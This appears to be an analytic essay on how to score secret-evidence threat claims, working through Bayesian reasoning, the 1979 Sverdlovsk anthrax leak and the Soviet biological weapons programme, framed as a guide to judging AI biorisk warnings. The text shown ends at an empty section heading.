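# Secret-evidence threat claims: what separated the confirmed from the inflated, and what this implies for AI biorisk warnings

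## Secret-evidence threat claims and how they are scored

A secret-evidence threat claim is a public or official warning of a danger in which those giving the warning withhold their main evidence from the people they ask to believe it. Governments made many such claims about hidden weapons during and after the Cold War, usually based on intelligence such as a defector's story, a laboratory test of a soil sample, or an analyst's reading of a photograph. Some of these warnings were later confirmed, others proved exaggerated or false, and a few are still disputed decades later. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now give similar warnings that their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they also withhold part of the evidence. The track record of the older claims can help readers judge the newer ones, provided that all are scored in the same way.

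### Why the evidence stays secret

Governments usually say they withhold evidence to protect "sources and methods". A published report can expose the person who supplied it, and a published photograph shows the other side what a satellite can see. US law makes the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the country's intelligence agencies, responsible for protecting both from unauthorized disclosure (text at FindLaw). *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) describes how states that catch another state breaking the rules often want to reveal it but hold back for fear of revealing how they know. It also reports that when the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, became better at guarding intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. This is only a partial solution, since well-informed states gain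 quiet influence over the agency and the public still has to take the evidence on trust.

Evidence may also be kept secret because it is itself dangerous. An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone do harm, and biology has many. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that the main security concern is increasingly biological information rather than biological material, and that existing safeguards are poorly suited to it. They want scientists to weigh how much a finding would help good and bad actors before anyone does the work, and then to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Some authors already do this. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, left the citations out of one paragraph of his own warning, reasoning that each link to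 a public hazard makes the dangerous details a little easier to find. Such secrets probably have to be kept longer than those that protect an informant. A file can be released after the informant retires or dies, but a dangerous technique may stay dangerous for as long as it works.

Either reason can be sound and still leave outsiders unable to tell a strong case from a weak one. Unscrupulous officials may also abuse secrecy, a risk acknowledged even in a War on the Rocks essay that argues for secrecy. Secrecy also affects how people judge information. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014) reports three experiments by Travers, Van Boven and Judd on judgements about US foreign policy. People gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. They rated government documents as higher in quality when they were secret, and thought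 better of other people's decisions when these were based on secret information. Such favourable judgements would be justified only if secret reports were more often right, and the audience cannot check whether they are.

### The parts of a claim, and the verdicts on it

Most of these warnings contain several claims. Saying that a country has an arsenal of germ weapons ready to fire implies that a programme exists, that it has reached a certain scale, that its purpose is military, and that someone has used the weapons or soon will. Existence, scale, purpose, and use or imminence each require different evidence, and a warning can be right about one and wrong about another.

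Iraq provides examples of most of them. In November 1990 US agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been far closer than almost anyone expected, so this was an error of scale on the low side. A decade later, the agencies were right that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes but wrong about what the tubes were for. The WMD Commission, the inquiry that the US president ordered into the failed intelligence on Iraq, describes both episodes in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005). Allegations that someone has used a weapon can be divided further. In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), a study of alleged toxin attacks in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, Katz and Singer separate three questions: whether an attack happened, what agent the attackers used, and who they were.

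Splitting a claim into parts also helps avoid overestimating the probability of the whole. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a programme exists, an 80% chance that it has the stated scale if it exists, a 70% chance that its purpose is military if both are true, and a 60% chance that use is imminent if all three are true. Each part is more likely than not, but the probability of the whole claim is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%.

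A claim counts as confirmed when later evidence, independent of the original source, has shown its core to be true. A defector repeating the old story in a memoir does not count as confirmation. A claim counts as inflated when later evidence has shown it to be false, or true only in a much weaker form than stated. It is unresolved when no later evidence has settled it. Katz and Singer, for example, thought the evidence strongly favoured the view that someone had used chemical or biological weapons, but held that nobody could give a definitive judgement.

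These verdicts do not judge anyone's honesty or competence. The WMD Commission faulted the agencies for letting their suspicion that Iraq had kept forbidden weapons harden into a presumption, and for failing to say how little evidence they had. It did not fault them for the suspicion itself, given Iraq's past conduct. A claim can also turn out true even though the argument for it was poor. Learning which kinds of evidence deserve belief therefore requires looking at the evidence as it stood before the answer was known.

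### How much a report should move belief

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a form that suits this problem well:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving such a report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick, an analyst who took part in a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) trial of the method on intelligence problems, calls evidence "diagnostic" when the two chances differ. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is coming as when it is not, the ratio is 2. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should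 not change the odds, however alarming it looks.

If the prior odds of a claim are 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) and a report is six times likelier if the claim is true, the report raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. Suppose the same informant's story arrives again a month later, through another office and under another heading. If an analyst multiplies by six again, the odds rise to 36 to 4, or 90%. That figure would be justified if the two reports came from unconnected informants. But someone who has told a story once will probably tell it again whether or not it is true, so the repeat has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the probability should stay at 60%.

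People in a large organisation can easily mistake repeated reports from one source for independent confirmation. The WMD Commission observed that the President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles for the US president, gave an impression of confirmation by covering the same topic day after day, even when all the reports came from one source. The notorious example is the informant code-named Curveball, who supplied virtually all the reporting on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities.

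Doubt about the informant weakens the evidence as much as double counting does. The ratio of six could come from a 60% chance of hearing the report if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If there is also a 30% chance that the informant is a fabricator who would tell the story in any case, the two chances become 72% and 37%, the ratio falls to just under 2, and belief rises from 20% to only about 33%. Even a reader who trusted the informant completely would end below 6% if they began at 1% rather than 20%.

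In practice analysts find it hard to judge a report separately from their starting estimate. Zlotnick noticed that they tend to rate its accuracy according to what they already think of the hypothesis. In 1962 Cuban refugees said they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana, and an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish had a ready reason to disbelieve them. Over Iraq, analysts accepted flawed reports that fitted their expectations, and some read contrary information as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. That inference is invalid under the theorem, because if finding evidence would raise the odds of a hypothesis, a proper search that fails to find it must lower them, if only a little.

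Evidence also goes out of date, a problem Zlotnick calls nonstationarity. A report on what a government intended in January is weaker evidence of what it intends in February, so old evidence is a better guide to whether a threat exists than to whether it is imminent.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the likelihood ratio is six or four. Zlotnick's answer is that analysts who argue in words disagree just as much, only less visibly. Katz and Singer were more cautious and assigned no probabilities. They sorted the evidence into twelve blocks, such as medical records and laboratory results, and ranked each block as high, medium or low on a combined measure of its natural ambiguity and the chance of deliberate deception. They then graded how strongly each block supported each rival explanation. They admit that the investigator's bias can affect every step, but a critic can see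 where it entered and substitute a different grade. That is perhaps as much as one can ask when much of the evidence is missing. In such cases the likelihood ratio is still useful as a check on the reasoning, even when nobody can fill in the numbers.

### Sources, and the features on which cases differ

Five features of a case affect how much its evidence should have changed anyone's mind: the type of source, independent corroboration, institutional incentives, political pressure, and the chance of later checking.

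The sources behind secret-evidence claims are mostly of four types. One is a defector with direct access, who took part in the work or saw it rather than hearing of it. In principle, this difference can be measured. Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources* treats reliability as the share of the original information that survives transmission, so if a witness who is 90% reliable passes on a story that was 50% reliable when it arrived, the result is 45% reliable. Another type is a single unvetted source, who may claim the same access as the defector, but nobody has verified that access or corroborated the story. Each detail added to an uncorroborated story makes it less likely that the whole story is true, although most listeners find a detailed story more convincing.

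A technical sample is physical material, such as soil or tissue, that a laboratory tests for traces of a weapon. Its great advantage over an informant's account is that it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But even a correct positive result can prove little without a chain of custody, meaning the record of who held the sample from collection to analysis, and comparison samples from people and places that were not attacked. Finally, inference is a conclusion about a hidden programme drawn from photographs, purchases or past behaviour, without a witness or sample. It is weakest at establishing purpose, because the same purchase often fits an innocent explanation nearly as well as a guilty one, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1.

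Independent corroboration means support from a source that could have contradicted the original one and does not derive from it. Tucker imagines two people who each guess at a seven-digit code, neither with any confidence. If they name the same number, the odds against coincidence are ten million to one, and the analyst can be nearly certain of the code after ruling out collusion and other common causes, such as a familiar telephone number. Agreement on a vague claim is much weaker evidence. Most of the non-specific reporting from human sources on Iraqi weapons came from the Iraqi opposition, whose members had an interest in saying that the weapons existed and could all have said so without ever meeting.

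Institutional incentives are what the organisation making a claim stands to gain or lose by it. An agency that has just missed a real programme, as the US agencies did in Iraq before 1991, has a reason to overestimate the next threat. Smaller incentives affect how analysts grade sources. Many services grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. Tucker cites research suggesting that most sources receive a B2, because that grade sounds favourable without committing the analyst to too much.

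Political pressure, in which leaders or officials push for a particular answer, is a separate problem. The US statute on the *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* calls for intelligence that is "objective, independent of political considerations". The WMD Commission found no evidence that pressure had altered the judgements on Iraq, though this finding relies on the analysts' own unanimous denials. If the finding is right, an agency can be badly wrong even without political pressure.

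Checking a claim later depends on someone getting inside the factory, the archive or the country. The Iraq Survey Group was able to search Iraq for the alleged weapons after the 2003 invasion. Most accusers never get that kind of access, so the settled cases are not a representative sample of all the claims governments have made.

Claims about biological weapons are especially hard to check, partly because of the treaty that bans them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, has 189 member states, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office. Members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and not to help anyone else obtain them. The treaty also protects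 the exchange of equipment and materials for peaceful purposes, so an accusation will often depend on a laboratory's purpose, which is the part of a claim that outsiders find hardest to judge.

Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that no independent body exists to verify compliance with the convention. A state that suspects another can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but Russia has a veto there, as the Soviet Union did before it. The convention has no inspectors, like those of the nuclear agency, to whom a government could pass a secret in confidence.

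Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022 after a 21-year deadlock, according to the Italian ambassador who presided over that year's conference, whose remarks are reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), an observer's account of the talks. By the end of August 2026, the working group had agreed on most of its draft report and had five negotiating days left, in December. The group is to advise a 2027 review conference on seven areas, one of which is compliance and verification, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Even success in December would not lead to inspections soon, because part of the text still under negotiation in August dealt with what future discussions of verification might cover.

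## The 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Ekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow. The United States charged that spores had escaped from a military laboratory there, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union answered that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The Americans were right about the escape, but the charge remained in dispute for more than ten years, and one of the most careful people to examine it leaned toward the Soviet explanation.

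Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium forms spores that can survive in soil for many years, and people catch the disease through broken skin, by eating infected meat, or by breathing in spores. Skin infections usually heal, but the other two forms usually kill if untreated. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson (1988) explained in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that doctors can hardly tell those two forms apart by their symptoms, because the same toxin does the damage in both.

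A natural outbreak was a serious possibility from the start. Soviet physicians counted 156 outbreaks among animals in the surrounding region between 1949 and 1978, according to Meselson's *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), his notes on talks with them. But the deadliest earlier outbreak of human anthrax in the Soviet medical literature, in 1927, had killed only 27 people.

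### The American charge

The story reached the West through émigrés. In October 1979 a Russian-language paper in Frankfurt printed a short item about a germ accident that had killed thousands, and a Soviet émigré told US intelligence that an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk had killed 40 to 60 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified reports, and the earliest are cautious. On 15 October CIA analysts treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation, and thought the evidence too weak to attribute the deaths to illegal storage of a weapon. The émigré's death toll was nearly right, but later estimates were much less accurate. Early in 1980 the Frankfurt paper put the dead at about a thousand, and by that autumn US Air Force officials were passing on unofficial estimates of up to 2,000.

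Analysts grew more confident when they went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site they already suspected of germ warfare research. They also found signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. This partly corroborated the émigrés' story independently, since nobody had collected the images with that story in mind. But roadblocks and disinfection would also follow an outbreak caused by meat, so only their position around the compound, and perhaps the minister's visit, favoured a military source over meat.

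By mid-March 1980 the agencies had reached a firm view. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that the disease was probably anthrax of the lungs, that an accident at the military facility had caused it, and that the number of victims implied more of the agent than any peaceful purpose would require. It also reported a "high probability" that the facility still had an active biological warfare programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but dissented on this last point, because it saw too little evidence that the facility was producing weapons in 1980.

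Some of the supporting arguments were poor. The committee noted that the Soviets usually announced natural epidemics but had been officially silent about this one. Yet health officials in Sverdlovsk had used newspapers and leaflets to warn residents about uninspected meat, and Meselson pointed out that the Soviet Union had for years withheld even ordinary health statistics. A CIA memorandum from about the same time called the evidence circumstantial but "compelling", partly on the grounds that the Soviets had relied almost exclusively on military forces to deal with the outbreak. Investigators who later reached the city found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical and public health work.

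### Tainted meat

The United States asked Moscow for an explanation on 17 March 1980, while members of the convention were holding their first review conference in Geneva. The Soviet Union replied three days later. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow's cable *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (1980) gives the text of the reply, which describes an ordinary outbreak among animals, followed by intestinal anthrax in people who had eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. The Soviet official who delivered it complained that the American approach had been in the press within 24 hours. Britain, though a close US ally, had not yet taken a position. Its government told Parliament in April that some features of the reports "remain puzzling" and that it would assess its own position after further clarification, according to Hansard (1980), the parliamentary record.

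According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, the CIA brought Meselson in as a consultant in 1980, and he believes he saw all the secret evidence that his CIA host saw, including reports from human sources. It did not persuade him. Most of these reports were second-hand accounts of what Soviet doctors had said. People had also kept falling ill for about six weeks, although the little that doctors knew about inhaled anthrax in humans suggested that symptoms appear within two to six days. US analysts explained the late cases by supposing that the cloud of spores had also infected cattle, which people then ate. Meselson doubted the sources because he saw no evidence in their reports of the intestinal cases this theory required. An American professor working in Sverdlovsk that spring had noticed nothing unusual.

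After years of refusals, four Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak met Meselson in Moscow in August 1986 and now gave him a full account. They said that a meat-processing plant near the city had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal properly, and that private owners had fed it to their animals. The infected meat had then reached makeshift markets and a ceramics factory, where almost a third of the intestinal cases worked. By their count, there had been 96 cases and 64 deaths. They attributed the near-absence of sick children to families keeping scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work. They showed Meselson 14 autopsy photographs of bleeding in the intestines, and told him that the inner surface of the lungs had been undamaged in every case.

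Three Soviet physicians on a lecture tour in April 1988 repeated the account to more than 200 American specialists. Meselson then called it "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. CIA analysts were still calling the account a fabrication.

Meselson has since denied that the Soviets duped him. He told the American broadcaster PBS that he had only called the bad-meat explanation plausible, had never said that the Soviets lacked an offensive programme, and had pressed them to admit independent scientists. He did press them, to his credit. But in his 1988 article he went beyond calling the explanation plausible and looked forward to Soviet documents removing "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". He also relied too heavily on the physicians' account. Several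 doctors gave it, with photographs, case counts and laboratory results, but all of that came through the accused government, which still kept foreign investigators out of the city, so it amounted to a single source. Meselson probably also doubted the American side because he had already helped to undermine the separate US charge of yellow rain attacks in Southeast Asia.

A clue to the outbreak's cause had been in print since 1980, when a Soviet veterinary journal named the villages where animals had fallen ill. Meselson found the villages on a map, and four of them lay in a straight line. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls thinking at the time that a highway running into the city from the south might explain this.

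### The cover story and Yeltsin's admission

By the end of 1989, Soviet officials were privately discussing how much to reveal. They expected questions because Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in the secret weapons programme, had defected to Britain in October. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published translations of some of their memoranda. A draft dated 19 December records a high-level decision to keep attributing the outbreak to natural causes, though its wording suggests that the military compound may have been involved. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a modest proposal to tell the West that the matter was under investigation and to exchange some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected on 10 January, writing that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange would contradict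 all the Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

These papers show that a Soviet denial was weak evidence. Officials based what they said on what they had said before, so Moscow would have issued much the same denial whether or not there had been a leak. The papers do not prove that spores escaped, and Yazov denied it even to his colleagues.

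Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he privately told President George H. W. Bush that an accident at a military biological installation had caused the outbreak. In May he told a Russian newspaper that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". This was a striking admission from a head of state, but it was hearsay, since Yeltsin was repeating what the security service had told him and gave no details. The chairman of his own committee on chemical and biological disarmament then expressed doubt that the infection had come from the military facility, and the cause still had to be investigated on site.

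### Mapping the victims

Meselson led a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the investigators pieced together the cases from other sources, the most useful being a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up from KGB records to compensate their families. The team checked the list against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, as well as nine survivors or their relatives. The autopsy slides showed damage between the lungs characteristic of inhaled anthrax. By April 1993, Meselson was reporting in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993) that the victims had breathed in the spores.

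*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), published in *Science*, gave the full results, with data on 77 patients, of whom 66 died and 11 survived. The key step was to work out where people had been during the day. Soviet physicians had reported that about 30% of the patients lived outside the southern part of the city, which suggested a scattered outbreak, as market meat might cause. The interviewers asked about workplaces and other movements as well as addresses. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of these locations, 57 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients lived in the strip but worked outside it.

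Five patients lived and worked well away from the area, but all five had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. If a single event infected everyone, it must have happened between 2 and 4 April.

The team then checked weather records from the local airport, which an American research centre had archived. Within that period, the wind blew along the line of the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed wind from that direction. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, the farthest about 50 km from the compound, with the first documented deaths on 5 April.

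The study was a real test of the American claim, because victims scattered across the city or a wind from another direction would have strongly supported the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat. None of the important data came from the émigrés whose stories had started the affair, and the Soviet authorities could hardly have tampered with weather records held in Colorado. People had kept falling ill for six weeks because inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for many weeks before they cause disease, as old experiments on monkeys had shown. The second wave of infection that US analysts had assumed was therefore unnecessary, and Meselson had doubted their sources for not reporting it.

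Meselson called the result "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, gave him credit for reaching the opposite of the conclusion he had earlier favoured.

### Purpose, scale and the preserved tissue

The core of the American claim was therefore confirmed, but the study left open what the military had been doing at the compound. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that might have come from the defensive research that the convention allows. US intelligence officials had put the figure at up to 10 kg, and American weapons veterans ridiculed the lower estimate. The original American reasoning was weak on this point, because analysts had argued in 1981 that only tens of kilograms could explain the large number of deaths, when the death estimates then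 in circulation were many times too high.

The size of the leak is a poor guide to the facility's purpose, since a large factory can have a small leak. Wade reasonably asked instead why the Soviet Union would have gone to such lengths to hide a mere research accident, though such a secretive government might have hidden a research accident as readily as a production one. Better evidence came from insiders. Participants in the weapons programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter on a vent at an anthrax production plant, and in 1992 Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that the country had run an offensive programme in violation of the treaty.

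After Vladimir Putin became president, Russian officials withdrew that admission and again described the Soviet programme as strictly defensive (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The defence ministry had never accepted that a leak caused the outbreak. In a 1998 interview, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior ministry official, said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although the government's list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19. He also said that foreign experts had found four different strains of anthrax, which he argued a single military release could not explain.

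Genetic work on preserved tissue has answered only part of this. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced DNA in samples from two victims. Only about 1.2% of it came from the bacterium, and the preservative had damaged it, but they could still reconstruct most of the bacterium's genome. They found no mixture of strains in either victim. An earlier study had reported signs of a mixture in other victims, but their samples held too little DNA for the same analysis, so they could not rule one out for the outbreak as a whole.

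The bacterium closely resembled natural strains and two vaccine strains, and showed no sign of genetic engineering. This helps in judging how the Soviet programme worked but is almost no help in determining how people caught the disease, because a natural strain could have reached the victims from a sick cow or from a military laboratory that had collected it years before. Sahl and colleagues treated the leak as already established, largely because of the 1994 study.

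## Pasechnik, Alibek and the Soviet biological weapons programme

The leak at Sverdlovsk exposed one military compound but left the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme unknown. Most of what outsiders now know about the programme comes from scientists who worked in it, especially Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992. They described a hidden network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and breached the Biological Weapons Convention. Later evidence confirmed their main claims, but not all of Alibek's additional ones.

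### A weapons programme behind a civilian front

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since 1928. Around 1971, while diplomats were still negotiating the convention, Soviet leaders approved a large expansion that would use new genetic engineering techniques. Zilinskas attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who had influence with the Communist Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov probably saw weapons as the quickest way to get money for it. According to a story that may be apocryphal, he said that the party's Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon.

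Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974 and presented as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), an account by a former British defence intelligence specialist, counts 52 sites and puts genuine civilian work at little more than 15% of the activity at any of them. The Ministry of Defence kept its own institutes and directed the whole effort.

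Every secret activity had a "legend", a cover story that gave it a peaceful or defensive purpose. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, explains that staff at a Biopreparat institute would tell curious local officials that it was secret because it did defensive research. Most of the scientists and technicians did not know the real purpose either. The cover story was clever because the convention allows defensive work, so a leak that an institute was handling a dangerous virus would fit the legend about as well as it fitted the truth.

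The KGB made a secret-evidence claim to the staff who did know the purpose. In compulsory briefings, it told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In fact, the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969 and destroyed its stocks soon afterwards. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the FBI and the US Army had encouraged the error by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was secretly continuing, until the White House and the CIA learned of the scheme in 1971. He concluded from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that this did not affect the Soviet decision.

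### What Pasechnik knew

In the mid-1970s the Soviet authorities offered Pasechnik his own institute in Leningrad. According to his Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, he had an unlimited budget and could recruit 400 of the country's best scientists. He learned the institute's purpose only later, from top-secret documents that Biopreparat sent him.

Pasechnik defected in late October 1989 while travelling abroad. Zilinskas writes that he turned up unannounced at the British embassy in Paris, but Urban (1993), whose *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* was the first interview Pasechnik gave, writes that he defected during a business trip to Britain. British intelligence officers questioned him at length in a safe house and shared the results with the Americans. They treated his information with caution at first because the West knew so little about him.

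He described how the programme divided the work. His own institute studied how to make germ weapons more effective, using harmless vaccine strains because it stood in the middle of a city. A plant at Obolensk, outside Moscow, handled the dangerous bacteria, and a laboratory at Koltsovo in Siberia handled viruses. The military tested the results on tethered animals on an island in the Aral Sea.

Pasechnik had direct access to his institute's work and to the orders that Biopreparat's council gave it. He knew about the programme's origins only from hearsay. He said that Ovchinnikov had proposed it to the party leadership in a memorandum, but he had heard this from friends in the Academy of Sciences and had never read the memorandum.

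In the interview he also volunteered that he doubted plague shells would be much use in battle, because the fighting could be over before anyone fell ill, and that the effort to create an antibiotic-resistant plague had not succeeded by the time he left. Someone inventing a story to impress his hosts would more likely have claimed the opposite. But he gave the interview more than three years after defecting, when he no longer had to establish himself, so it is only weak evidence of how restrained he was in 1989.

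### Private protests

Britain and the United States kept the matter quiet. President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in early December 1989 and did not mention it. On 14 May 1990 their ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite for Britain and Jack Matlock for the United States, delivered a joint private protest, saying they had information about a large secret programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and sees it as a sign that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world.

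Two days after that, the US Secretary of State, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took a limousine to see a monastery at Zagorsk, a town near one of the army's main germ warfare institutes. On the way, with only two interpreters in the car, Baker handed over a short paper on what the United States knew. Shevardnadze replied that he didn't think it could be true but would look into it.

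Bush raised the subject privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. Soviet officials then met twice in Zaikov's office to draft an answer. The talking points Shevardnadze used on 1 August, preserved as *Biological weapons* (1990), include the sentence "We have no biological weapons." They also include an offer to let the Americans visit any site they had named, and an invitation for American scientists to work there. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to an unpleasant episode that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that "Lying is always unproductive."

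Gorbachev's role is less clear. Hoffman was unsure what Gorbachev had known before Zaikov's letter. Leitenberg is sure that Gorbachev knew and lied, citing Politburo documents in which the leadership was already discussing the programme in November 1986 under the label "Special Problems". The leadership planned to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. Zilinskas's account also supports Leitenberg's view, as it describes a secret decree ordering gradual cuts that Gorbachev approved in 1987.

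Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior British and American officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme. None of this was public, largely for political reasons. At their June 1990 summit, Bush and Gorbachev also had to deal with German unification, the Soviet economic crisis and the stand-off with the Baltic republics, which wanted independence (National Security Archive, 2020). Western leaders needed Gorbachev's cooperation, and a public accusation could have helped his hard-line opponents.

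Pasechnik's allegations are more believable because political pressure ran against them. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had strong reasons to hope he was wrong, yet they kept raising the allegations in private and were not using them to win votes or prepare the public for a war. But the secrecy also made the allegations easy for Moscow to deny and left independent scientists unable to test them. The British press did not name Pasechnik until January 1993.

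### The visits, the admission and the second defector

The Soviet offer of visits was weak evidence of innocence, because a government with something to hide could make the same offer if it expected to control what the visitors saw. The visits were a better test, because the experts knew from Pasechnik where to go and could have found ordinary vaccine laboratories there. In January 1991 a joint British and American team secretly inspected several Biopreparat sites, the first outsiders to do so. They left more suspicious, according to Hoffman, but they saw none of the military institutes. John Major, Thatcher's successor, reportedly told Gorbachev "We've got the goods on you!" in Moscow later that year.

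After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, President Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that there had been an offensive programme and banned it by decree. Some months later, his foreign ministry told the United Nations in a declaration that the work had gone on at sites including the institutes Pasechnik had described in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo.

Yeltsin's admission went against his country's own interest, which usually makes an admission strong evidence, but Leitenberg writes that the United States forced it out of him. A new leader who needed Western help might have conceded more than he knew to be true. The internal Soviet papers don't have this problem, because Zaikov and his colleagues wrote them before the collapse, for readers who already knew of the programme, and had no reason to invent a violation to satisfy Washington. Hoffman and Leitenberg could use the papers because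 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, had kept copies.

Alibek left for the United States with his family in 1992, after Yeltsin's admission. Born Kanatjan Alibekov, he was a Kazakh physician and army colonel who had become Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988. He carried two identity papers, one identifying him as a civilian employee. Alibek had overseen tests across the network and dealt regularly with the army and the Kremlin, whereas Pasechnik had run a single institute.

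*Biohazard*, Alibek and Handelman's (1999) memoir, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, a five-year plan with nearly 300 projects, and a new weapon every year. It puts the stockpiles at hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of plague and smallpox. Davis reports that after Alibek's defection Britain and the United States were confident enough to challenge Russia openly about continuing work.

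Alibek's evidence was not fully independent of Pasechnik's. Both men came from the same organisation, and by 1992 Western intelligence had been working with Pasechnik's account for almost three years, so interrogators could easily have led Alibek towards it. Since Yeltsin had already admitted that the programme existed, Alibek's main contribution was to show its scale and how the civilian institutes served the army.

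There was also physical evidence of the programme's scale. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the army moved its anthrax production to a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. When Kazakhstan became independent, Moscow lost control over who could enter the plant. Hoffman published a photograph of the interior, supplied by the American official Andy Weber, and described a factory ready to make tons of anthrax if ordered. That capacity is also strong evidence that the programme was offensive, because it is hard to think of a peaceful or defensive use for so much anthrax.

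The claim that the Soviet Union ran a large offensive programme in breach of the treaty is therefore confirmed, even though Russian officials later withdrew Yeltsin's admission. The programme's size is still uncertain. Urban put Biopreparat's workforce at 25,000. Davis estimated at least 50,000, with perhaps another 15,000 at the military sites. The Irish Times reported several thousand scientists and technicians, who may have been only the specialists in a much larger workforce.

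### What the West had missed

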